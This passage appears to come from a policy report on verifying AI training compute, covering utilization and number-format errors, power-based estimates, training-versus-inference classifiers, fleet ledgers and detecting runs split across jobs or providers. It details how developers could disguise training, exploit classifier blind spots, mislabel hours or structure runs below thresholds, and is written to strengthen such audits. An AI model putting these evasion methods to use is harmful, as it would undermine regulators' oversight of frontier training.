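An auditor without counters has to assume a utilization, and the choice can change the answer severalfold. Recent figures are often near the bottom of Erben and colleagues' 20% to 60% range, or below it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady training on Nvidia's B300 chips, and 18% once the slow periods after restarts are included. In the jobs that Pedersen and colleagues studied, utilization as measured by the developers' software averaged 35% on 1,024 chips but only 14% on 5,888. At those two utilizations, the run on the 20,000 H100s would be 5.4 × 10^25 or 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

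A chip running at a lower percentage of its peak isn't necessarily doing less computation. The B300 has a 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP per second in the Beam report, so 21% of peak is about 470 trillion. An H100 at 40% performs about 400 trillion. An auditor therefore shouldn't apply a percentage typical of one generation of chips to the next.

### What could explain a 10% gap

The declared 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP is about 10% below the measured 6.2 × 10^25. Counter error alone could explain the gap, since an error of five percentage points either way gives a range from 5.4 to 6.9 × 10^25. But even a perfect measurement would exceed an honest declaration, for several reasons.

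One possible explanation for the gap is recomputation. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results, called activations, and calculate them again when adjusting the parameters. Running the model once accounts for 2N of the 6N FLOP per token, so repeating all of that work raises the total by a third, and repeating about a third of it would produce the whole gap. Pedersen and colleagues found the full effect in a model that generates images and video. The developers' software gave a utilization of 26%, while the counters gave 34%. Including recomputation raised the software's figure to 33%. The European Commission allows developers to leave recomputation out of their declarations, so if it explains the gap, the lower declaration would be correct.

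The short formula can omit more than the 6% of work found for Llama 3.1 405B, especially for small models that process long texts. The fuller formula in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) gives 58 billion FLOP per token for an 8-billion-parameter model, about 20% more than 6N.

Failures add work that the declaration may not include. If the job failed every three hours, like the run on about 16,000 GPUs described earlier, it would stop about 700 times in 90 days. If it had to repeat ten minutes of training since the last checkpoint each time, the repeated steps would take up more than 5% of the 90 days, and the counters would record them as ordinary training.

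Slow restarts, by contrast, lower the average utilization without adding FLOP. If the provider measured 40% while training ran smoothly but the true average was 36%, the estimate would fall to 5.5 × 10^25 and the gap would disappear. The auditor should therefore ask for an average over the whole period.

Finally, the developer may have used some of the machines for experiments, which the Commission also lets it leave out. Experiments normally appear as separate jobs in the scheduler's records. Restarts appear in those records too, and as drops in tensor activity. Recomputation happens inside ordinary training steps, so the auditor will probably need the developer's training settings to confirm it.

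Even if none of these explanations held, the gap of about 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP would be too small to train a separate, undeclared model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

### Number formats and sparsity

The calculation so far assumes that the chips worked with 16-bit numbers. They can also use 8-bit numbers, and the newest can use 4-bit numbers, both of which are faster but less precise. An H100's peak doubles to 1,978 trillion FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers. The tensor counter measures busy cycles regardless of format, but a busy cycle with 8-bit numbers contains twice as many operations as one with 16-bit numbers.

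This could reverse the finding about California's threshold. If all the training used 8-bit numbers, the same 40% utilization would mean 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the threshold of 10^26. Developers usually mix formats, so Pedersen and colleagues calculate an average peak weighted by the FLOP in each format. With half the FLOP in each format, the estimate would be 8.2 × 10^25. It would pass 10^26 only if more than about three-quarters of the FLOP were 8-bit.

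The auditor therefore needs a source for the number format. The newer NVML readings that Wassermann and colleagues list separate some types of tensor work, including integer and 16-bit, but have no separate entry for 8-bit floating point. The developer can supply the format, but the measurement then depends partly on the party whose declaration the auditor is checking. The formula 6 × N × D avoids this problem because it counts each multiplication once, whatever the format.

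Developers' utilization figures need the same care. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* compares the speed of 4-bit training with the chip's 16-bit peak, so its utilization can legitimately exceed 100%. Anyone converting that percentage back into FLOP has to multiply by the 16-bit peak.

Sparsity causes similar confusion. Some chips can skip multiplications by zero when half the numbers in a matrix are zeros arranged in a suitable pattern. Manufacturers often advertise the resulting peak, which is twice the "dense" rate for ordinary matrices. The 4-bit study had to halve a published figure to get the dense one. An auditor who forgot to halve the figure for the 20,000 H100s would get a measured estimate of 1.2 × 10^26 and wrongly conclude that the run had crossed the threshold.

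### Estimating computation from power

Some providers that rent out bare machines will have no readings from inside the chips but will know how much electricity the machines used. Enskat and Wiesner found that power rises roughly linearly with utilization. Their fitted lines predicted a chip's power to within about 10% on average, or about 1% with a separate line for each number format and batch size.

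An auditor has to work in the other direction, inferring utilization from power, which makes the error larger. On an A100, each percentage point of utilization added about 4.5 watts, so a 10% error in a reading of 300 watts would shift the inferred utilization by nearly seven points. The method also fails when a chip is mostly waiting for data. In the runs that trained on one text at a time, the chips did almost no calculation but still drew about 60% as much power as in the runs with 128 texts.

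The more basic difficulty is that the energy used per operation varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured matrix multiplications on an A100 and found that they used from 0.79 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule per operation, about a 25-fold range. Most of this variation came from number format. With 16-bit numbers alone, energy per operation still varied by a factor of two, mainly because multiplying zeros takes less energy than multiplying other values. Ordinary training wouldn't span the full 25-fold range, but even a factor of two is larger than the gap between the measured 6.2 × 10^25 and the 10^26 threshold.

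Kimpson and colleagues also calculated how much undeclared computation an operator could hide from a power record. The upper bound was 1.16 times the chip's full capacity in the declared format over the same period, and they constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41 times that capacity. Their calculation assumes a perfect meter, but the A100's built-in energy counter, which they used for the experiments, has no published accuracy.

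Power readings are better suited to checking other readings than to replacing them. *Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a report on hardware for verifying AI workloads, lists performance counters as a source of FLOP counts. It lists power as a way to test whether those counts are plausible, because power readings are hard to falsify without physically modifying the equipment.

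## Telling training from other workloads

Counters can show that a customer's chips performed 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but not whether the work was training or answering users' questions. To rule out undeclared training runs, the auditor needs workload classification, which means inferring from records whether each job beyond the declared ones was training, inference or something else.

### The trace that training leaves

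Training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference (6N FLOP versus 2N, where N is the number of model parameters). Rahman and Tajdari treat this as a physical limit on concealment because a developer can spread the extra energy use over time or train less, but can't eliminate it without removing the step that changes the model. An auditor can't see the ratio directly without knowing how many tokens the chips processed, but the workload's pattern over time is easier to see.

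Each training step has a forward pass, which computes the model's predictions; a backward pass, which computes adjustments to the parameters, called gradients; and an optimizer update, which applies them. Inference has only the forward pass. The update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the chip's power draw dips briefly. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the current drawn by a single Nvidia H200 and found that this update was the most useful feature for recognizing training. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

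Large runs add another rhythm because the chips work on different pieces of text and have to combine their gradients before the next step. They all calculate, exchange data and start again together. According to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), the cycle takes about a second, and power falls by roughly 30% during the exchange. The rhythm can continue for weeks, but it drifts when a chip overheats or a network link slows down, because all the chips have to wait for the slowest one.

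Ordinary inference is less regular than training. When a model writes answers, it produces one token at a time for a changing set of users, and the chips spend much of their time waiting for memory. But during prefill, the stage when the model reads a user's prompt, it processes all the prompt's tokens at once, which loads the chip much like the forward pass of training. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 non-training configurations on an H100 and measured how many operations each performed per byte of memory traffic. In 101 of them, or 35%, the figure fell within the range for training. An auditor who looked only at chip load would confuse some of these workloads with training, so a classifier needs readings over time.

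Training workloads don't all have the same power pattern. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), 16 machines training an image generator varied in their power draw between about 12 and 48 kilowatts, a wider range than when the same number of machines trained a language model.

### Declare, classify, follow up

Heim and colleagues outlined how a provider could check what customers say they are running without reading their code. The provider first lists the hardware configurations it offers that could train a frontier model efficiently. It then runs or simulates known workloads on each one and uses the measurements to set thresholds or train a classifier. Customers who want one of these configurations must prove their identity and declare what they will use it for. The provider tests the declaration by running the classifier on the customer's jobs, and staff look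 more closely at cases where the classifier is unsure.

Most customers rent too little hardware to enter this process. For the rest, Heim and colleagues expected large-scale training in 2024 to use tens of thousands of accelerators at a fairly constant rate, with distinctive traffic between machines and little traffic to the internet. Utilization figures in more recent technical reports suggest that usage is less constant than they expected in runs that restart every few hours.

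Early evidence that classifiers could tell training from inference was encouraging but indirect. Classifiers trained on the MIT Supercloud dataset, published in 2022 with measurements from more than 3,000 jobs on accelerators, were about 95% accurate at distinguishing ten types of AI model, but their task did not include separating training from inference. Heim and colleagues noted that the researchers who built the dataset had run most of the jobs themselves, on few hardware configurations, and that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) still listed workload classification as unsolved.

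### A test with disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari ran the most direct published test of whether ordinary telemetry can identify training. Once a second, they recorded power, temperature, memory used, memory activity, GPU utilization, two clock speeds, and data sent and received over the PCIe link. They collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific computing, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The runs averaged about five minutes of GPU time.

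The classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It first classified whether the work was AI, then whether it was training. For the second step, Rahman and Tajdari withheld the absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed, leaving only the shape and repetition of the signals. They did this so that an evader could not disguise training just by running the chip at a level typical of inference.

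The classifier was 98.2% accurate on 30-second windows of telemetry. It recognized 98.9% of the training windows (recall) and correctly identified 96.9% of the others as not training (specificity). Nearly half of the training runs were disguised, so these figures include harder cases. When the researchers tested the classifier on a GPU model left out of its training data, accuracy on undisguised work stayed above 99%, which matters because auditors will not have examples from every new chip.

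In each of five rounds, the researchers invented new ways to disguise training, measured how many succeeded, and retrained the classifier on them. The 20 families of disguise included altering how busy the chip looked, using less memory, imitating other work, mixing training with inference, and spreading training over several GPUs. New disguises often worked well at first, and several cut detection below 20%. After the classifier was retrained on examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time.

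The more informative test left out one family of disguises at a time and then tested the classifier on it, because a real evader would try something new. The classifier detected 95.2% of training on average, but only 59% in the family where it did worst. It caught at least 99.6% in each of the four families that used several GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this partly to the traffic between chips, which is hard to disguise. But their nine readings don't include NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs, so the classifier must have picked up that traffic through its side effects.

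Detection was worst when the evader had studied how the classifier worked. The classifier caught 43% to 87% of these disguises when they were absent from its training data, and as few as 6% before any retraining. An auditor should therefore keep a classifier's details secret and expect to update it. The 43% figure matters less for compute thresholds because it comes from a light form of fine-tuning that changes few parameters, and a developer would not train a large model from scratch that way. Gargiulo and Kulp also had the most trouble with this class of disguise, catching 48% to 88% of cases. Adding a rule to look for the optimizer update raised detection to at least 98%.

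Disguising training also slows it, by 28% to 69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. If the same slowdown applied in the Northlake example, the developer would need between 53 and 124 million accelerator-hours instead of 38 million. The extra hours would appear in the billing records even if the classifier missed the training.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to a frontier run. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs in any test, while Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 16,384. They expect larger runs to be at least as distinctive because the chips communicate more, which is plausible but untested. Their collection also lacked inference servers handling many users at once, which are probably among the most common innocent jobs in a large data center. They also assumed that the counters were trustworthy, but Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) note in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on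 GPUs for AI Governance* that someone with privileged control of the machine can forge or suppress them.

Classifiers can mislabel an unfamiliar innocent workload as training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) applied two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp to new recordings from one GPU. The version hardened against disguises labeled every window of prefill as training. The other version mislabeled only 2.4% of prefill, but it missed all the training in one run that shared the GPU with inference. An auditor could not have predicted from the classifiers alone which error each would make.

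### When few jobs are training

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose a provider has 10,000 jobs, of which 20 are large training runs, and tests one window from each job at the rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured:

true alarms = 20 × 0.989 ≈ 20

false alarms = 9,980 × 0.0306 ≈ 305

Only about 6% of the alarms would be genuine, compared with 97% in the study, because most of the runs in the study were training. The share would be even lower for an auditor looking only for undeclared training. If 18 of the 20 customers had declared their runs, the auditor would get 305 false alarms and two genuine ones. To reduce the false alarms to about 20, the classifier would have to correctly identify 99.8% of the jobs that aren't training.

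The provider can raise the suspicion threshold at which the classifier reports a job. The classifier then raises fewer false alarms but misses more training. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a provider would probably prefer a high threshold, to avoid bothering legitimate customers, and that a regulator looking for secret training would accept more false alarms.

Filtering out small jobs first reduces false alarms. On Meta's research clusters, more than 90% of jobs used less than one eight-GPU machine, and no such job could cross a threshold of 10^25 FLOP by itself. Suppose only 200 of the provider's 10,000 jobs are large enough to matter, including all 20 training runs. At the same error rate, the classifier would wrongly flag five or six of the other 180 jobs, and nearly four out of five alarms would be genuine. The real error rate might be higher, because the remaining non-training jobs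 are large AI workloads, which are the most likely to resemble training. The filter also fails if someone splits a training run into small jobs and nobody adds up their compute.

Large jobs run for days or weeks, so the auditor can combine many windows, but the false alarm rate depends heavily on the rule for combining them. A 50-minute job contains 100 windows of 30 seconds. If errors occurred at random and one suspicious window were enough to flag a job, the auditor would flag about 96% of innocent jobs. Requiring most of the windows to look like training would flag almost none. Kimpson applied a majority rule to recordings from one GPU, raising an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows looked unlike the declared work. The rule caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of inference and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

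However, errors are correlated across windows. A server that only does prefill may look like training in every window, so watching it for a month would only repeat the mistake. Kimpson and colleagues accounted for this by simulating whole days of data-center power, with the same underlying job running throughout each day. Their test combined 288 five-minute windows and wrongly flagged 3 of 2,000 days without training. The most effective disguise they found hid up to 73% of individual windows, but the test still caught 87% of training runs disguised this way within a day. Nearly all of the runs it missed would have stayed undetected however long the test continued.

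The table applies these rates to the invented provider. The last row is only a rough guide because it uses a rate for simulated facilities as a rate for jobs.

| Method | Innocent jobs tested | False alarms | True alarms (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One window from every job | 9,980 | 305 | 20 |
| One window from each large job | 180 | 5 or 6 | 20 |
| A day of windows from every job | 9,980 | about 15 | 17 with the best disguise |

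The simulated inference had no regular rhythm, which makes the result in the last row look better than it should. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that some ordinary workloads are regular, including those on dedicated prefill servers and large batches of model evaluations. These jobs would trigger the alarm day after day. The customer's declaration helps here, because a provider that knows a machine is a prefill server can check that explanation once instead of investigating every alarm. A provider could manage a few dozen such checks if each began with a question to the customer, but reporting every alarm straight to a regulator would be much harder to justify.

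### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning combines training and inference in the same job, whereas the methods so far assume they are separate activities. The model writes answers to a set of problems, software scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The updated model then writes the next set of answers. *Jet-RL* (2026) describes each step as combining token-by-token generation, prefill and training, and notes that generation usually runs on the same software that companies use to serve users.

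Generating answers often takes most of the time in reinforcement learning. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour et al. (2026) measured it at 49% of each step for a 32-billion-parameter model, and 58% when the answers involved long reasoning. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports more than 95% when the maximum answer length reached 32,000 tokens or more. The most detailed account comes from the developers of Olmo 3, an open model. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) found that generation used 87% of the energy in the post-training specific to their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. They call this work "functionally identical" to large-scale inference. The chips that updated the model sat idle about 75% of the time, waiting for answers.

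A classifier that labeled such a reinforcement learning run window by window would call most of it inference. Even if each label were correct, the job as a whole would be training, and California's threshold explicitly includes reinforcement learning. The developer wouldn't need to disguise anything or accept slower training, because the method itself mixes inference with weight updates.

How visible the updates are depends on how the developer arranges the chips. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang, 2026) describes the main options. If generation and training take turns on the same GPUs, every chip shows some training. If they run on separate groups of GPUs, either in turn or at the same time, one group does only inference for the whole run. *CTRL* (2026) presents a system that runs both activities concurrently on the same chips.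 The regular one-second beat is also likely to weaken, because an update may have to wait for the longest answer in the batch, and that answer's length changes from step to step.

None of the detection studies discussed here tested reinforcement learning at any scale. Rahman and Tajdari do not list it among their workloads, and the recordings by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Kimpson do not include it. The simulations by Kimpson and colleagues cover only training in which all the chips step together. Sharma and colleagues measured power during reinforcement learning on up to 80 GPUs, but they did so to save energy and did not try to classify the workload. The closest evidence is Rahman and Tajdari's result for disguises that mix training with inference. On a single GPU, the classifier caught 87% of the main version when it had not seen that disguise before, and on several GPUs it caught nearly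 all of it. This is mildly encouraging for reinforcement learning in which generation and training share the same chips, but it is little evidence about how well a classifier would handle a group of GPUs that only generates answers.

An auditor might still recognize such a group by its network traffic. After an update, the training chips have to send new parameters to the generating chips, whereas a model serving the public can keep the same parameters for weeks. Answers written for training can also stay inside the data center instead of going out to users. Both signs are reasonable to look for, but nobody has published error rates for them, and a company generating synthetic data or running evaluations would also keep its output inside. Ansari warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation as the two converge.

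Generation adds less to a compute estimate than its share of time suggests. Generating a token takes a third as many operations as training on it, so if the developer trains once on every token the model generates, generation accounts for about a quarter of the operations, even when it takes most of the time and energy. An auditor who counted every accelerator-hour at 40% utilization would therefore considerably overstate the run's compute, and one who ignored the hours labeled as inference would understate it. The tensor counters avoid both errors because they measure operations regardless of purpose. If the customer's total across both groups of chips is below the threshold, the auditor doesn't need to classify the work.

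## Adding up jobs, accounts and providers

To rule out an undeclared run, an auditor has to add up jobs as well as classify each one. Adding up the work of a provider's whole fleet shows whether a large block of chip time is missing. The auditor then has to add up jobs across accounts and providers, because a developer may have split one run into parts that look harmless separately.

### The fleet ledger

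The subtraction that tests for undeclared runs can be written as a ledger for a fixed period:

fleet capacity = declared training + inference + other work + idle time + downtime + unexplained remainder

A fleet of 100,000 H100s has a capacity of 216 million accelerator-hours in 90 days. The other figures in this example are invented.

| Entry | Million accelerator-hours | Records that support it |
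|---|---|---|
| Declared training | 82 | Job accounting records that match the declarations, tensor counters |
| Inference | 75 | Customers' statements, workload classification, traffic to users |
| Other work | 22 | Job accounting records, workload classification |
| Idle time | 20 | The scheduler's list of free machines, low power draw |
| Downtime | 11 | Health checks, repair records |
| Unexplained remainder | 6 | None |
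| Fleet capacity | 216 | Chip inventory |

Idle time and downtime need evidence too, because an operator could use either label to hide a secret run. Power readings are good evidence, since a chip can't train a model while drawing almost no electricity. Among the large entries, inference has the weakest evidence because it depends mostly on how jobs are classified.

Rented bare-metal machines make the whole ledger hard to complete, because the customer usually holds the job history. Northlake's reservation of 41.9 million accelerator-hours would be 19% of this fleet's capacity, and all of it would count as unexplained until Northlake supplied its job history.

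### How small the remainder has to be

What share of the fleet's hours a run needs, at 40% utilization, depends on the fleet's size:

| Fleet | Capacity in 90 days | Share needed for 10^25 FLOP | Share needed for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 216 million hours | 3.3% | 33% |
| 1,000,000 H100s | 2.16 billion hours | 0.33% | 3.3% |

The remainder in the example is 6 million hours, or 2.8%, which would be just too small for a run at the EU's threshold if the other entries were correct. Any error in those entries changes the remainder by the same number of hours. If true inference use is 5% lower than recorded, the remainder grows to 9.75 million hours, enough for 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

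The 40% utilization figure is also a guess, since nobody has observed the run. At 60%, 4.7 million hours would be enough for 10^25 FLOP, so the auditor should assume the highest utilization an evader could plausibly reach. The example fleet then fails the test even if every entry is correct.

California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP is much easier to check. An auditor could leave a fifth of the 100,000-chip fleet unexplained and still rule out a run of that size, even at 60% utilization. For a million chips and the European threshold, the combined error has to stay below about a third of a percent, and the counters are far less accurate than that. Hours are easier to measure than operations. A provider can probably count them to within a fraction of a percent because it bills for them, but it is harder to show what the chips did during those hours.

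Even a correct label can hide a second model. Suppose Northlake declares a training run of 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP that took 38 million accelerator-hours at 40% utilization. If its engineers actually reached 50%, the run took only 30.4 million hours, and the other 7.6 million were enough to train a second model with more than 10^25 FLOP. The hours for both models would be listed under "declared training".

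Tensor counters would expose this trick by showing too many operations, but Scher and Thiergart describe a similar loophole in recomputation, which repeats calculations to save memory. If Northlake falsely claimed to repeat the model's entire forward pass, it could explain away another 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP as recomputation. The auditor therefore needs the hours, the counters and some evidence of the training settings, as well as the declared total.

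Some hours don't need a label. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the network so that chips can exchange data quickly only within a small group, or pod, of perhaps 128. A pod of 128 H100s can perform about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilization, or 4% of the European threshold. If the pod can't take part in a larger run, the auditor can subtract all its hours without asking what the chips did. However, the limit could rule out legitimate work that moves a lot of data, such as inference on images or video.

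Remainders that look safe in one quarter can add up over several. On the 100,000-chip fleet, a remainder of 1% in each of four quarters totals 8.6 million hours, enough for 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The auditor therefore has to carry each remainder forward to the next quarter.

### Fixing the total with a chip inventory

All of this assumes the auditor knows how many chips the operator has. An operator who left 3,250 H100s off the list could complete a 10^25 FLOP training run on them in 90 days, and the ledger for the other chips would still balance.

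Export controls offer a partial model for such an inventory. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes inspections in which officials compare the number of chips and a random sample of serial numbers with the operator's records. The US agency in charge already holds export licenses and shipping records, but these show what companies have shipped over the years, not what is in a building today. Only foreign data centers with a special authorization have to keep inventory logs and report on them twice a year.

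A random sample can be small. If 3.25% of the machines on a list were missing or fake, checking 100 at random would have a 96% chance of finding at least one. In a fleet ten times as large, the same number of bad machines would be only 0.325% of the list, and 100 checks would have a 28% chance of finding one. The inspector would need about 1,000 checks to restore the 96% chance. Sampling from the list also can't reveal unlisted machines. To find those, the inspector has to pick machines in the hall and look them up on the list.

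A matching serial number doesn't prove that a machine works. Avellar and Grunewald cite a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server manufacturer Super Micro. It alleges a scheme that used non-working replicas, with copied labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for servers that had already gone to China. An operator who listed such replicas in a fleet ledger would have to explain why they did no work, most easily by recording idle time or downtime. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors physically test whether the equipment is operating.

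### Adding up one customer's work

Auditors use the fleet ledger to look for missing hours. They then add up the recorded hours by customer to look for structuring, which means splitting one training run across jobs, accounts or providers so that no part reaches a reporting threshold. The term comes from finance, where people break up large payments to avoid reports to the authorities.

Avellar and Grunewald propose "compute provisioning audits", in which the provider would collect allocation logs and bills under each customer's identifier, estimate the FLOP of each job, add up the estimates and compare the result with the customer's total billed accelerator-hours. The provider would send the totals to the government or an accredited auditor twice a year. To limit intrusion, the audits could cover only customers above a certain number of accelerator-hours per quarter.

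They rate this mechanism as moderately effective, though without a trial. Because reports come only twice a year, a 90-day run could be finished and in use before the report arrived, and a run that straddled two reporting periods would show up as two smaller amounts. The sum therefore has to cover any period in which a run could have taken place.

### Two algorithms for detecting structuring

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, offer the most detailed method for this. They consider consecutive jobs, in which each job continues from the partly trained model that the last one produced, and parallel jobs, which train copies of a model on different data and exchange updates. They also consider masking, which means disguising training as other work. Their method uses four thresholds:

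| Threshold | What it limits | How to set it |
|---|---|---|
| C | Total compute | The legal limit for a group of jobs; about 1% of it for a single job |
| R | Compute per second | Low enough that a frontier model would take at least three to four years |
| B | Traffic between machines within a job | Comparable to the speed of the best connections between GPUs |
| D | Data exchanged between separate jobs | Model size times the expected number of updates, reduced by a few orders of magnitude |

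The first algorithm classifies individual jobs. It counts a job as training if the customer says it is. Otherwise it compares the job with C, R and B. A job that reaches all three counts as training, one that reaches one or two counts as "potentially training", and one that reaches none is cleared.

The second algorithm takes one customer and every period between the start of their first job and the end of their last. Within each period it does three sums over the jobs that might be training:

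1. It adds up jobs that ran one after another.
2. It adds up jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more data than D.
3. It adds up combinations of the two.

If any sum reaches the legal limit, or its rate reaches R, the customer goes on a list for inspection. As written, the algorithm checks every possible subset of jobs, and 40 jobs have more than a trillion subsets. In practice, a provider would only need to find the largest sum in each category.

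A test of total compute would not flag the failed attempt in Northlake's sample entry. The attempt lasted about seven hours and could have performed at most 4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the 10^24 that Seferis and Fist suggest for single jobs when the legal limit is 10^26. But training a 10^26 FLOP model in three years takes about 10^18 FLOP per second, the peak rate of roughly 1,070 H100s. Northlake's job ran on 16,384 H100s, so the algorithm would flag every attempt because of its rate, however short the attempt was.

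The same rule also flags many honest customers. With the EU's limit of 10^25 FLOP, the rate threshold falls to the peak of about 107 H100s, or fourteen eight-GPU machines, and any customer with a job that size would go on the inspection list. The first sum also adds consecutive jobs without checking whether they belong together, so a company that trained eleven unrelated models of 10^24 FLOP each would look like an evader. Seferis and Fist accept this because they would rather inspect too often than miss a run, and they expect few companies to be large enough to be affected. That is reasonable for a limit of 10^26 FLOP but much less so for 10^25.

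### Few providers, verified customers and shared reports

Seferis and Fist base the method on the assumptions that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, that providers record the necessary measurements and verify their customers' identities, and that they report large jobs to one another or to a central body. They also assume that an evader wants a finished model within about 18 months. They would consider the method successful if evasion took three years or more, because the rest of the field would have advanced by then.

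The number of providers is a weak point at the lower threshold. A run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days needs about 3,250 H100s at 40% utilization, and a tenth of that run needs 325. Far more companies can supply 325 chips than can host a frontier model.

Heim and colleagues argue that an evader would need more than ten providers, which would be hard to find and harder to use unnoticed. That number can't hold in every case, because it depends on how far the run exceeds the amount each provider has to report. A run ten times that amount needs more than ten providers to keep each part below it, but a run only 1.5 times that amount needs just two. Regulators can improve the chance of detecting a split run by making providers report customers whose compute use is well below the legal limit. Seferis and Fist examine single jobs at 1% of the limit for the same reason.

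Identity matters even more for the second algorithm, because it takes one customer's jobs as input. If two companies secretly share an owner, the algorithm counts them as two customers and never adds their jobs together. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) would make providers responsible for noticing when one entity poses as several. It suggests that providers probably do some of this already, to stop customers from evading their terms of service. Avellar and Grunewald recommend commercial services that trace a company's real owners through public filings, but warn that these can miss a sophisticated evader when their data is old or incomplete. At the very least, a provider should add up compute by owner instead of by account.

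Seferis and Fist concede that providers so far share reports only to a limited extent, and they see the main obstacle as political, since several countries would have to cooperate. They suggest replacing customers' names with identifiers to protect privacy. The totals would be correct only if each customer had the same identifier at every provider, so somebody would still have to match the names. Avellar and Grunewald point to a precedent in the American rules that let banks share information about suspected money laundering. Without similar rules, each provider sees only its own part of a run and has no reason to suspect it.

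### Can disguise only add activity?

In support of their method, Seferis and Fist argue that a customer can add fake activity to mask a training job but can never reduce the compute, rate or bandwidth that training needs. A job that exceeds the thresholds will therefore still exceed them however the customer disguises it.

This is largely right for compute, because the algorithm uses the theoretical capacity of the hardware that the customer rented, which the customer can't lower by making the chips look less busy. Disguised training also takes more hours, which raises the figure. A developer can lower the rate by using fewer chips for longer, but the threshold is set so that training below it would take years.

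The claim is wrong for bandwidth, as sources cited by Seferis and Fist show. Parallel training normally exchanges updates after every step, but newer methods let each group of chips train separately for many steps before exchanging updates. In the cited experiments, this cut communication by a factor of about 500 with similar results. Training needs less bandwidth than it used to, so a bandwidth threshold based on current practice can become outdated.

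Rahman and Tajdari make a different objection, that the whole defense fails if providers can't reliably tell what their customers are running. This is too strong as a criticism of the first algorithm, whose thresholds can flag a large job without recognizing it as training. But it applies fully to the next step. Most large jobs will be flagged, and somebody has to decide which of them are really inference. That decision depends on the classifiers and on what inspectors are allowed to see. If a disguised training job passes as inference, its FLOP are left out of the total.

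### Training in nearly independent parts

Seferis and Fist admit that their method fails in one case, when parallel training jobs exchange almost no data. The second algorithm adds parallel jobs together only if they exchange more data than the threshold D.

The size of the problem depends on how much a developer can reduce communication. A model with 400 billion parameters at two bytes each takes 800 gigabytes to exchange in full. If Northlake updated the parameters once every 16 million tokens, its run would have about 1.4 million updates, and exchanging the whole model each time would move about 1.15 million terabytes. A method that needed 1/500 as much data would still move 2,300 terabytes. The algorithm would connect the jobs if the auditor had set D a thousand times below the normal amount, at 1,150 terabytes, but would miss them if D were only a hundred times below it, at 11,500 terabytes.

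No practical value of D would help if the parts were truly independent. Seferis and Fist give the example of a mixture-of-experts model whose experts, the subnetworks that handle different tokens, are trained separately and combined only at the end. Other researchers have reported that this can work, but at a scale far below the frontier.

They argue that each part of a frontier run would still be large. At 40% utilization, a run of 10^26 FLOP over 100 days needs about 29,000 H100s. If it were split into ten equal parts, each would use about 2,900 chips, well above the rate threshold. With a hundred parts, each would use about 290, which is below the threshold, and they agree that detection would then be harder. So the method is reasonably safe as long as training can't be divided into many small, independent parts.

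It is uncertain how long that will last. The low-communication training experiments that Seferis and Fist discuss, from 2023 and 2024, used four servers with eight GPUs each to train models of up to a billion parameters. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) concludes that such methods make parallel structuring "significantly more feasible than before", but says it is unclear how likely anyone is to try it. It cites INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet on groups of chips that synchronized only once every 38 minutes. Seferis and Fist expect regular exchanges to reveal a split run, but the timing doesn't have to be regular. A provider could instead look at how much data a job exchanges and with which addresses, though it would need other providers' records to interpret this.

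Proposals with much lower limits have the same problem. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that an earlier proposal for an international agreement didn't deal adequately with training spread over several sites. That proposal would require the registration of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. About 200 clusters of exactly 16 H100s, none of which would have to be registered, could perform 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilization, if a developer could make them work together efficiently.

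Random sampling of chips avoids the threshold problem. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) analyzes a scheme in which chips' built-in software occasionally saves a snapshot of their work, and an inspector later examines a random sample of the chips. It proves that a developer can't lower the odds of detection by spreading a run over more chips for less time each. With twice as many chips, each is about half as likely to have saved a snapshot of the run, but the inspector is about twice as likely to pick one of them. The result holds whether the chips work at the same time or one group after another. The scheme requires snapshots, which providers don't have today, and every chip in the run must be in the pool the inspector samples from.

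### Carrying FLOP forward from one job to the next

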